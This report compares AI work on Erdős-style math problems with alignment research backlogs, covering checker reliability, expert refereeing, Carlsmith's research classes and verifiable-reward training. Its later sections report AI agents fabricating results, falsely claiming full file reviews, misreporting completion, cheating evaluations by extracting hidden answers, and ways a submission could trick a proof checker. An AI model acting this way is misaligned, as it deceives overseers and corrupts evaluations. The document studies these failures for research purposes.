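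The shared database behind the site has finer labels than open and solved. Huschenbeth, a contributor to DeepMind's library, lists several in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (2026). "Falsifiable" marks an open problem that a finite computation could disprove, "verifiable" one that a finite computation could prove, and "independent" one that the usual axioms cannot decide. A solver can use these labels to decide whether a computer search is worth trying. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 576 resolved and 645 unresolved problems in a snapshot of the database from 17 October 2026.

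Entries also record partial results and attempts. Bloom opened them to comments in August 2025, and soon afterwards Wouter van Doorn posted progress on Problem 1102. Terence Tao replied that he had found a flaw, and the two argued until Tao agreed that the proof worked. Later readers can see the objection and its answer, so they don't have to raise it again.

Finally, a curator makes judgements about the problems on the list. According to Epoch AI, Bloom chose problems for FrontierMath Erdős that were independent of each other, so that solving one would not immediately solve another. Without that condition, a count of solved problems could exaggerate what a model had achieved. Problems 728, 729 and 401 had separate entries, and nobody seems to have known beforehand that one argument would solve all three.

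### Ten entries from alignment backlogs

Three published backlogs show roughly what alignment researchers have instead. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes open problems that members of the company's alignment team thought were important. They call it a "tasting menu" and say it is not comprehensive. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) Alignment Project, contains theoretical questions about how training shapes what a model learns. The shortest of the three, Andrew Critch's *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), sets out two problems for mathematicians and computer scientists who enjoy building theories.

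The table below applies five tests to ten entries from these lists:

- **Fixed:** would two competent readers take the entry to be the same question?
- **Judge:** could a neutral third party tell whether somebody had solved it? This is the test for a "concrete" problem that the LessWrong user agg proposed in 2023.
- **Alone:** can somebody attempt it without first answering another open question?
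- **Status:** does the list record whether it is open and what people have tried?
- **Matters:** would a full solution clearly help to make AI systems aligned, or to find out whether they are?

Problem 11 on the Erdős list would get "yes" in the first four columns. The grades are this report's judgments, and a reasonable reader could move several of them by one step. In the "fixed" column, "partly" means somebody could complete the statement with existing concepts, and "no" means a central term has no agreed definition.

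| Entry | List | Fixed | Judge | Alone | Status | Matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how aligned a model is | Anthropic | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Find out when a model's written reasoning is faithful | Anthropic | partly | no | partly | no | yes |
| Get good performance from a strong model that a weaker one supervises | Anthropic | partly | partly | yes | no | yes |
| Make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge | Anthropic | partly | partly | yes | no | partly |
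| Define a statistic that reveals a concealed goal | AISI | no | no | no | partly | yes |
| Bound how fast further training erodes safety constraints | AISI | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| Find a learning rate at which debate training converges to honesty | AISI | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Find a prior that favours simplicity and allows fast optimal planning | AISI | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly |
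| Define which quantities an algorithm controls | Critch | no | partly | yes | no | partly |
| Specify good reasoning on fixed hardware | Critch | partly | partly | yes | no | partly |

None of the ten has a fully exact statement, even those that look like theorems. AISI wants an upper bound on how fast models forget their safety constraints during further training. Read literally, this has a useless answer, as Problem 728 did, because a model cannot lose more than all of its constraints in one step. An acceptable bound must be tighter, but the entry leaves open by how much. The entry on priors has a similar gap. A prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence arrives, and AISI wants one that favours simple hypotheses and lets an agent compute its best plan quickly. A prior over a single hypothesis might allow quick planning but would be worthless for real systems, so somebody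 has to specify how rich the range of hypotheses must be.

For several of Anthropic's entries, a judge can recognise failure or progress but not success. To test whether a model has unlearned something, researchers try to extract it. One successful extraction proves that the method failed, but a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it worked, because the right prompt may not have been found. Supervision by a weaker model is easier to score. In Anthropic's example, researchers trained GPT-4 under the supervision of the much weaker GPT-2. Testing against held-back answers shows whether a new technique is better than the last one, although no particular score would mean that the problem was solved.

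A model's written reasoning is harder to judge. Deciding whether it is faithful requires knowing how the model reached its answer, and finding that out is another open problem on Anthropic's list. The same difficulty is worse for AISI's statistic for concealed goals. The statistic is supposed to correlate with any internal objective that differs from the training objective and that the model is actively hiding, but nobody can measure that correlation without an independent way to tell which models have such an objective.

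An item can also be easy to start but have no clear end point. One reader of agg's question doubted that all of Neel Nanda's 200 interpretability problems met the standard, and picked out a suggestion to look through a collection of neurons for interesting ones. A student could begin that today, but a third party could not judge when it was done.

The last column of the table is a concern for optimists. Four entries clearly matter, but a neutral judge could not recognise a solution to three of them. The importance of the other six depends on some further assumption, and for all of these a judge could recognise a solution at least moderately well. For example, the learning rate for debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge, matters if developers train models that way. Unlearning limits what a model can do but does not change its aims. Ten hand-picked entries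 cannot establish a pattern, and the same person graded both columns. A real pattern would not be surprising, though, because researchers usually make a broad question exact by adding assumptions, and each one could make the answer irrelevant.

Anthropic calls many of its listed questions about measuring alignment "vague or ill-defined" but adds that they might be critical to decisions about deploying future models.

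### What people could fix now

Much of the work these lists need is clerical. AISI restarts its numbering in each subsection, so several questions are number 1, and Anthropic's entries have no numbers. An editor could assign permanent numbers in an afternoon. Recording partial results, failed attempts and who is working on each item would take longer but requires no new discoveries. Bloom started his site for his own use and had ChatGPT write its code. Alignment researchers could keep such records in, for example, the Math for AI Safety list, a public repository that opened in 2026.

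AISI has made a start by separating established subproblems from questions on which it is "not aware of prior work". Like Bloom's disclaimer, this is a statement of belief about the literature that others can correct. Critch labelled his page a draft and promised updates. Both of its problems are dated 28 November 2016, and a newcomer would have to look elsewhere for any later work on them.

Tracking a problem's status is only partly clerical work. A curator can record that three groups have worked on chain-of-thought faithfulness (whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reached its answer) and link to their papers, but cannot mark the problem as solved until people agree on what counts as a solution.

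Completing a statement is harder than filing it, though it may not need new ideas. For the bound on forgetting, somebody would have to choose a mathematical model of training, a measure of whether a constraint still holds, and a threshold below which the bound is useful. These are the same sort of repairs as the ceiling in Problem 728. Bloom could not ask Erdős, who died in 1996, what he meant, but alignment researchers can ask the people who wrote the AISI agenda. Those people might find that they had not decided. The forum could try to work out what Erdős intended in Problem 728, whereas the choice of a useful bound on forgetting depends on what developers need to know, and different developers may need to know different things.

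Other entries require a concept that nobody has yet. Critch's question about control is the clearest case because the rest of the problem is stated exactly. His game is a short program that takes an agent's source code as input. The program searches for a proof that the agent will output 1, and sets a prize A to 1,000,000 if it finds one and to 0 otherwise. It then runs the agent, which earns A if it outputs 1 and A + 1,000 if it outputs 2.

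An agent that treats A as already settled will output 2, since 1,000 extra points are better than none. The search then finds no proof that it outputs 1, so A is 0 and the agent earns 1,000. An agent that regards itself as controlling the result of the search will output 1 and, if the search is long enough, earn 1,000,000. Critch concludes that the agent does better if it treats the search as something it controls, but it still needs a general rule for deciding what it controls. It doesn't control a variable that is set to 3, but perhaps it does control one that is the output of an exact copy of its code, and adding a comment to that copy shouldn't change the answer. Critch suspects that the rule involves degrees of control, and he leaves open what those degrees would measure.

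Anyone can run the game and check the scores, so a judge could use it to reject a bad definition of control, but no list of such games would define control.

### Questions that nobody can yet state

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that the important part of alignment is of this last kind. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion about what mathematicians could do for the field, he argued that treating alignment as a mathematical problem is a step forward from treating it as a programming problem, but that it is more of a philosophical and conceptual problem. He thinks the field lacks a basic theory of what minds are, and he doubts that anyone can usefully point newcomers at the parts that matter. In his view, people would have to live with unresolved questions for years and stay willing to replace their main concepts. A backlog entry with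 a number, a status and a success criterion tends to encourage people to resolve questions quickly and keep the concepts they started with.

Another commenter in that discussion gave the example of finding an account of counterlogicals, which are claims about what would follow if a logical or mathematical falsehood were true, such as if 7 were even. Critch's agent faces something similar when it considers outputting 2 although a proof exists that it will output 1. There is no such situation to examine, so researchers need philosophical progress even to list the properties a good account should have. The commenter did not think this made progress impossible, but added that a formalised version would have to be tractable without losing its relevance to AI.

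If this is right, rewriting the backlogs would produce many exact problems about peripheral parts of alignment but none about the central ones. The four important entries in the table are some evidence for this view, but it is hard to test, because any question that someone states exactly can then be dismissed as peripheral.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has remarked that in mathematics too, finding the statement is often the harder part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem from his own work that he knew to be true as soon as he thought of it. The proof would have been straightforward but hundreds of pages long, and writing down the exact statement was straightforward too. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding a framework that made it easy to express. He adds that research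 is not always like this.

Litt's remark supports both sides. Mathematics, like alignment, evidently has questions that nobody can state yet, and mathematicians have often found the missing concept in the end. Critch describes one case close to alignment. Bayesian inference, the standard theory of how to revise uncertain beliefs, assumes unlimited computing power, and for a long time it was unclear what it would mean for a real machine to be sensibly uncertain about a mathematical claim. Logical induction, which Critch helped to develop, is an algorithm that provably satisfies many reasonable requirements in the long run. The next step is his hardware problem, which is to find a procedure with comparable guarantees for a computer with exactly 1 GB of memory. That problem was much harder to state before logical induction existed. So it is possible to turn a philosophical question into one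 with provable answers, though this case took several people years of work, and the result is still far from a method for training safe models.

If Litt is right that the statement is often the harder part, then Erdős, Bloom and the forum had often done that part before a model began, so the results on the mathematical lists are limited evidence about alignment. AI systems now do much of the translation into Lean, and GPT-5.2 Pro could adapt its argument in a day once people had told it which version of Problem 728 they wanted. None of the campaigns on the lists measured how often a model could find the definition missing from a question like Critch's.

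## What a cheap and reliable checker makes possible

Most attempts at a problem fail, even when the problem is stated exactly. Known success rates on the mathematical lists ranged from under 2% to 9%. Companies can tolerate such low rates because a failed attempt uses some computing time and almost no human attention, but this is true only if sorting the successes from the failures is automated.

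### What a solution costs

If an attempt costs c and a share p of attempts succeed, a solution takes 1/p attempts and costs c/p on average. Epoch AI applied this to FrontierMath Erdős, where each attempt had a budget of $300 and GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 3% of the time. The expected cost is about $10,000 per solution ($300 / 0.03), which may be modest for an important open problem.

This leaves out the cost of checking. If checking an answer costs k, the cost per solution becomes (c + k)/p, so at a hit rate of 3%, each dollar spent checking an answer adds about $33 to the cost of a solution. With Lean, k is the cost of a little computer time. Astra's 66 failed attempts ended without a verified submission, so nobody had to read them. The model could also use Lean to test drafts before submitting them. If a mathematician had instead spent a day checking each answer, at $1,000 a day, the cost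 of a solution would have risen from $10,000 to about $43,000.

The hit rate is an average over the list. In Epoch AI's repeated attempts, Astra solved one conjecture six times out of six and never solved 56 others. So $10,000 buys, on average, one solution to some problem on the list, and the buyer can't choose which. That is fine for a mathematician who would welcome a solution to any of the 68, but less useful to a developer who needs to know whether one particular safety method works.

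### What a fallible judge costs

Checkers can make two kinds of mistake. Let s be the share of right answers that a checker accepts, and f its false-accept rate, the share of wrong answers that it passes. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and 3% are right, giving 30 right answers and 970 wrong ones. If the judge accepts every right answer (s = 1) and 5% of the wrong ones, about 49 wrong answers get through, and only 30 of the 79 accepted answers are right. The last column of the table gives the result for the same judge when half of all answers are right.

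| False-accept rate | Wrong answers accepted, of 970 | Accepted answers that are right (3% hit rate) | Accepted answers that are right (50% hit rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | about 49 | 38% | 95% |
| 20% | 194 | 13% | 83% |

A checker who accepted one in twenty wrong answers could grade a class reasonably well if half the students were right. If only 3% of answers to hard open problems were right, most of the answers the same checker accepted would be wrong. For 90% of the accepted answers to be right, the checker could accept only about one in 290 wrong answers.

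Google DeepMind's run on 700 Erdős problems gives a rough value of f for a real judge, an AI verifier that accepted 137 wrong answers. If the verifier rejected no correct answers, it accepted those 137 out of about 625 wrong ones, a false-accept rate of about 22%. If it rejected some correct answers, the rate was slightly higher.

Making more attempts produces more right answers and more wrong ones in the same proportion, which leaves someone with more answers to sort. Trying again until the judge approves is worse. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem and submits 20 different wrong answers to a judge who passes each with a probability of 5%. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is 64%.

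Wrong answers get through when the judge misses their mistakes, so a second look by the same judge is unlikely to catch them. Training a model on a judge's approval can also leave mistakes that the judge misses, because the training rewards an overlooked mistake as much as a correct argument. The average answer may improve while the remaining errors become harder to see. Combining many studies will not remove an overlooked error that they all contain.

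### AI judges

Cheap judges of written proofs already exist. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best inexpensive open-weight models did as well as frontier models on pass/fail grading, at 1–10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous vote made the accepted proofs more reliable but rejected more good proofs than a majority vote did.

In the formula, the share of accepted answers that are right depends on p and on the ratio of f to s. A stricter judge that rejects a third of the right answers therefore still raises that share if it cuts the false-accept rate by more than a third, though each accepted solution then takes more attempts.

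Overall agreement with human graders can be a poor guide to a judge's value. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a grading procedure that cut false accepts on written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5. The procedure also rejected more correct proofs, and overall agreement with human graders did not improve. But if 3% of attempts are correct, cutting the false accept rate from 20% to 8% would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 13% to as much as 28%. That would be a real gain for anyone running thousands of attempts, although most accepted answers would still be wrong.

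For *LemmaBench* (2026), expert mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs of research-level lemmas that an AI judge had accepted. They agreed with the judge on 67–83% of the proofs, depending on which model had written them. When the judge instead had to approve each step separately, it tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that a mathematician would ignore.

AI judges can also all make the same mistake. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI systems grade university-level proofs, asked for a proof of a false statement. Some solvers submitted proofs that relied on invented algebraic facts, such as a property that polynomials in two variables are known not to have. Human graders gave these answers 0 out of 1, but nearly every frontier AI judge gave them 0.9, so a panel of these judges would have agreed almost unanimously on the wrong grade.

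### Lean and programs that test an answer

Comparator, the checker in FrontierMath Erdős, is designed for submitters who may be trying to cheat. A dishonest submission could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, switch off Lean's own checks, or leave a difficult step unproved by using "sorry", Lean's placeholder for missing proofs. Comparator compares every definition that the statement depends on with a trusted copy, replays the whole proof from scratch and rejects any use of "sorry", which keeps f as close to zero as any checker gets. Users still have to trust Lean's kernel, Comparator itself and the sealed environment in which it runs, but not the solver.

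That figure applies to the formal statement, which may differ from the intended question. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Requiring formal proofs keeps Lean's false-accept rate low but also lowers s, because Lean cannot accept a correct argument until somebody has formalised it. A proof can also be correct without being useful to read, and the public leaderboard on the Lean website accepts any solution that passes Comparator, whether or not the code is readable.

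A simpler kind of program tests an object that the solver has built. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one of a new size can be extremely hard, but a short program can check a proposed one by comparing each pair of rows. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) call this difference in difficulty the generator–verifier gap. They collected 113 problems with this gap, most of them unsolved, and identified six new results by two OpenAI models.

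Some of Wang and colleagues' programs give weaker assurance. When the task is to find an exact formula for a number known only approximately, the program accepts a formula that agrees with the number to as many as 20 decimal places. Two different formulas could agree that far, so they treat a match as a high-confidence conjecture until somebody proves it. A solver could also cheat by writing the known digits into the answer. To discourage this, they show at most five significant figures in the question and have a language model look for forbidden tricks, so the check again relies partly on a fallible judge.

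Epoch AI points out further limits. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test. For problems that do ask for an object, a program can confirm that a proposed one works but can't show that none exists, so a solver may be searching for something impossible. An estimated 10–40% of the problems in Epoch AI's own collection of this kind have no solution of the required form. Checkers can also be faulty, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers would not reliably have recognised a correct solution.

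### Expert referees

The First Proof project gives the best measurements of what human checking involves. In the first round, the organisers let people discuss the answers on a message board. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, they soon found that some answers were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". They therefore ran the second round like a journal.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how thirty referees judged four AI systems' answers to ten problems, each of which had a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and brought the referees to Harvard for two days in June. A referee could rate an answer essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An error counted as minor if the referee was so confident a specialist could fix it that the correction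 would need no review.

The editors rated five of the 39 answers essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected 19. One system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees and gave a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human proof.

The errors in the bad answers were often where a hurried reader would be least likely to notice them. The referees repeatedly found answers that worked out routine steps in meticulous detail but justified the hardest step only by appealing to "standard arguments". On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author and used it to prove the result in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. On the problem about random processes, the same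 model cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, which allows for exceptions. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

The expert referees could not judge every answer quickly. One answer relied on a claim about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence. It presented the claim as fact and cited two papers, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a long time on the claim and concluded it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether to reject the answer or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

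If all thirty referees worked both days, the grading took 60 days of expert work, or about a day and a half per answer. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten answers for $117 in total, so checking an answer cost far more than producing it. The most expensive of the four systems cost $4,799. At a day and a half each, refereeing one answer to each of the roughly 4,000 problems in OpenAI's October campaign would take about 6,000 days of expert work, or roughly 24 years for one person.

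By the third round, in October, the answers had become cheaper and better, but checking them still took about as many people. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems for $36, and that ProofCouncil, a system that calls Astra and other models many times, solved nine for $1,888. Thirty experts again met for two days to check the answers.

The organisers also began to give negative marks for wrong answers, so that a system would do better to decline a problem than to guess. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. In the formula, a system that can recognise its own failures raises p among the answers that reach the judge, which reduces the work of checking and makes an approval more trustworthy.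 These benefits hold only to the extent that the system assesses its own answers accurately.

These referees had advantages that reviewers of alignment research would often lack. They had a correct human solution for comparison, and they could point to a missing step because a proof has to contain every step its conclusion depends on.

### Carlsmith's three classes of research

Joe Carlsmith divides research into three classes (making a number go up, normal science and conceptual research) that differ in how a reviewer can judge a result. Results are easy to check when the goal is to raise a number, such as a model's accuracy in predicting internet text. Alignment researchers can also measure how often a model flatters its users or cheats on its tasks, though these scores are only proxies.

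The questions that reviewers ask in normal science have no exact scoring rule, but people have a fairly good record of answering them. Carlsmith credits this record to experiments and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. He thinks progress is slower where these are harder to use. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to a working brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

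Reviewers of conceptual research must judge it without either kind of help, and they don't find out later who was right. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include theories of agency, descriptions of how an AI system might become dangerous, and strategies that nobody can test yet. People working on such questions keep disagreeing, which he takes as evidence that human judgement is weak in this area.

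This classification depends on how people can evaluate a piece of work, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A question can also change class. Researchers discussed deceptive AI systems for years before they had models capable enough for experiments on the subject.

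Because of these differences, Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable research first and using it to improve the checking of the rest. Automated researchers could run large numbers of experiments on methods that help people judge difficult work, such as debate or breaking a judgement into smaller parts. They could also study models' internal computations for signs that a model is not honestly doing its best. He is cautiously optimistic that this could lead to an AI system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, without any major conceptual advance that nobody can test. He expects that getting from there to safe superintelligence will need conceptual work.

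Another reason for this order is that some AIs doing the research might sabotage it. A developer who can't rule this out has to rely on checking the output, and Carlsmith expects those checks to be stronger for experiments and proofs than for conceptual arguments.

His plan has a weak point at the transition. Suppose people can reliably judge problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third. Researchers could train a model on the first level and test it on the second to estimate how it would do on the third. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that the model might have learned to produce work that looks good to people. Such work would be hard to distinguish from good work on the first two levels, and the difference would appear only on the third, where nobody could detect it.

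### Is judging easier than producing?

The plan also assumes that people can recognise good research they could not have produced. Mathematics has many examples, such as the Hadamard matrix. Commenters on Carlsmith's essay discussed at length whether the same holds for conceptual work.

A commenter argued that normal science depends heavily on conceptual thinking, and gave an example from biology. Some sources say that certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, take about 1 millisecond to be reabsorbed, and others say about 10. Repeating the experiments would confirm both numbers. According to the commenter, the smaller number is the time the chemical takes to leave the gap between the cells, and the researchers who reported it wrongly assumed that it leaves by reabsorption, when most of it drifts away. Measurements alone don't reveal a mistake like this,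 so somebody has to suspect that an experiment is measuring the wrong thing.

Carlsmith agreed that forming the suspicion takes conceptual thinking. But once an AI system has suggested the explanation, biologists can probably test it, which makes it normal science by his definition. In this example, judging the explanation is much easier than producing it.

The commenter replied that this covers only one of the two answers a reviewer might give. If a researcher asks an AI system whether a paper is missing a key idea and the system names one, the researcher can usually check whether it matters, but if the system finds nothing missing, the researcher has no way to confirm that. The commenter said that current models already fail in this way, by approving an analysis that contains a basic confusion.

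Carlsmith answered that this problem also arises outside alignment. A developer who asks an AI system for a more efficient model design can measure the design it proposes, but cannot tell whether the system overlooked a better one. He sees no reason why getting an AI system's best work should be much harder in alignment than elsewhere if the system isn't deliberately holding back, and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. Another participant suggested the more modest standard that the system be not much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations.

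The commenter's argument is stronger where safety depends on a finding that nothing is wrong. A developer who misses a flaw in a safety argument may release a dangerous model, whereas one who misses a better design loses some efficiency but still has a design that works. Carlsmith himself allows that mistakes in judging research may matter less in other fields. His reply is stronger for work that proposes something, such as a new training method or a new explanation of an experiment, because people can test the proposal.

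The disagreement is partly about how often a checker accepts flawed work. Lean rejects any proof with a missing step, but nobody knows how often reviewers accept flawed work because they found no problem with it. Alignment researchers could estimate part of this rate by planting known flaws in research papers and counting how many the reviewers miss, but the estimate would apply only to kinds of flaw that somebody had already thought of.

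## Whether ability gained on checkable problems carries over to research judged by people

Developers use checkers to train models as well as to sort the models' answers. This training helped make the models good at mathematics, but it is less clear whether it made them better at research that only people can judge.

### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats four steps:

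1. The training software gives the model a problem, such as a calculation with a known answer or a coding task with tests.
2. The model makes several attempts, which may include long written reasoning.
3. A program compares each answer with the known one, or runs the tests, and awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The software updates the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more probable and attempts like the failed ones less probable.

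In a common version, each attempt's weight in the update is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success has a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems near the limit of the model's ability, and harder ones as it improves.

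Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check millions of answers quickly, whereas First Proof's expert referees needed up to a day and a half per answer. Models now do extremely well on checkable mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers.

When no program can check an answer, developers can train a model on the approval of people or AI graders. Suppose a task is so hard that all 20 of the model's attempts are wrong, but the grader passes one by mistake. Training gives that attempt a weight of +0.95 and each of the others −0.05, so the model learns to produce more answers like the one that fooled the grader.

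### Two predictions

One prediction is that general reasoning ability carries over. A model trained on mathematics may learn to divide a problem into parts, notice its own mistakes and give up on a failing approach. All research requires these skills, so if the model learns them, its research should improve along with its mathematics, even without training on research.

The other prediction is that ability is weaker where training had no reliable signal. An AI agent would write good code, because code can be tested, but choose experiments poorly. If graders saw only its final reports, it might also have learned to make unfinished work look finished.

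These predictions are hard to test by comparing old and new models, because a new model usually differs in size and data as well as in this kind of training. Even within mathematics, ability was uneven for a while. In an interview with Epoch AI in early 2026, Daniel Litt said that models made real attempts at combinatorics, but in algebraic geometry they mostly looked for a published result and added a step or two. By October, OpenAI's model had results in most broad areas of mathematics. This improvement fits both predictions, because answers in all of those areas can be checked.

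### Judging philosophical arguments

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge arguments about conceptual questions. The researchers reasoned that people can agree about an argument more easily than about a conclusion. For example, philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant to a version of the theory restricted to finite cases.

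The dataset has 951 critiques of short texts on subjects including AI safety and decision theory. Experts, mostly Cooper, rated each critique for qualities such as correctness and strength. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes.

One text presents an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of the argument is that its first premise already contains an "ought". Human raters scored this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The raters scored it low because the first premise only describes Aunt Dahlia's belief, and the moral claim enters through the second premise.

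Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model ranked two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, counting bigger mistakes more heavily. The best model, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ranking, and stronger models generally did better. They also compared ten pairs of models, where one model in each pair used long written reasoning and the other did not. Reasoning reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and left it unchanged in one, and the differences were generally small compared with the uncertainty. Their best guess is that models learn this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the training does not generalise to conceptual questions.

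The comparison is weaker evidence for that guess than it looks. In six of the ten pairs, the researchers switched reasoning on or off in the same model, which tests the effect of thinking for longer, not the effect of training. The other four pairs compared separate models, and the reasoning model did slightly better in three of them. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also had a much lower error (0.094) than the company's non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 (0.127), although the two may differ in other ways. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

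A developer could run a better test by having one model judge the same critiques before and after its training on checkable problems. Outsiders rarely have access to both versions.

### Two unpublished research questions

Judging an argument is only a small part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

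One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. The authors rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tabular data paper 1.

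The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from a bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' early ideas. But the agents dropped the ambitious ones after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

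The agents also responded badly to criticism. Each could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The reviewer raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A better reviewer might not have helped much, because the agents already had a negative verdict and could not find a better idea. It is also unclear how good the AI reviewer was, since both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

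In earlier trial runs without extended reasoning, the agents made the same kinds of mistakes, and also reviewed the literature poorly and wrote much worse. So extended reasoning helped with some work that people have to judge, but it did not fix the agents' poor choice of experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

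We can infer little about the agents' success rate from two rejections. OpenAI's October campaign in mathematics had a hit rate of 9%, and at that rate two attempts would both fail 83% of the time. How the agents failed is more informative. They did well at engineering and badly at deciding what evidence would settle the question, as the second prediction implies. But the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The researchers also could not use Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research.

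The researchers found no significant attempt to misrepresent results in the final papers. Subagents, helpers that the main agent directs, invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case because it was told to check their work. Other research agents have done worse. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases the benchmark's creators inspected.

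### Reports of unfinished work

A person who delegates research usually reads the agent's report first. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how far such reports can be trusted. They gave agents five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as checking a payment system's code before release or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set was small enough for the models to take in at once. The transcript showed which files an agent had opened, and a file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one distinctive line of it.

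In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, its report was misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or did not disclose what it had left unread.

| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs with a misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 76% |
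| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 85% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 80% |

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers compared stronger and weaker models in two model families, and the stronger ones were no more honest about incomplete reviews. False claims would probably be less common in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

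Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause. Developers often give a single reward for a whole attempt, so if a grader sees only a convincing final report, training rewards the agent whether or not it did the work. A grader might score a false claim of completeness above an honest admission that the work is unfinished. They did not test this explanation, but OpenAI blamed similar false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI then rewarded the model for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after that change and still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

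Similar behaviour also occurs in programming, even though code can be tested. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had sent its changes to the wrong place. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

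The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by the hours they would take a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

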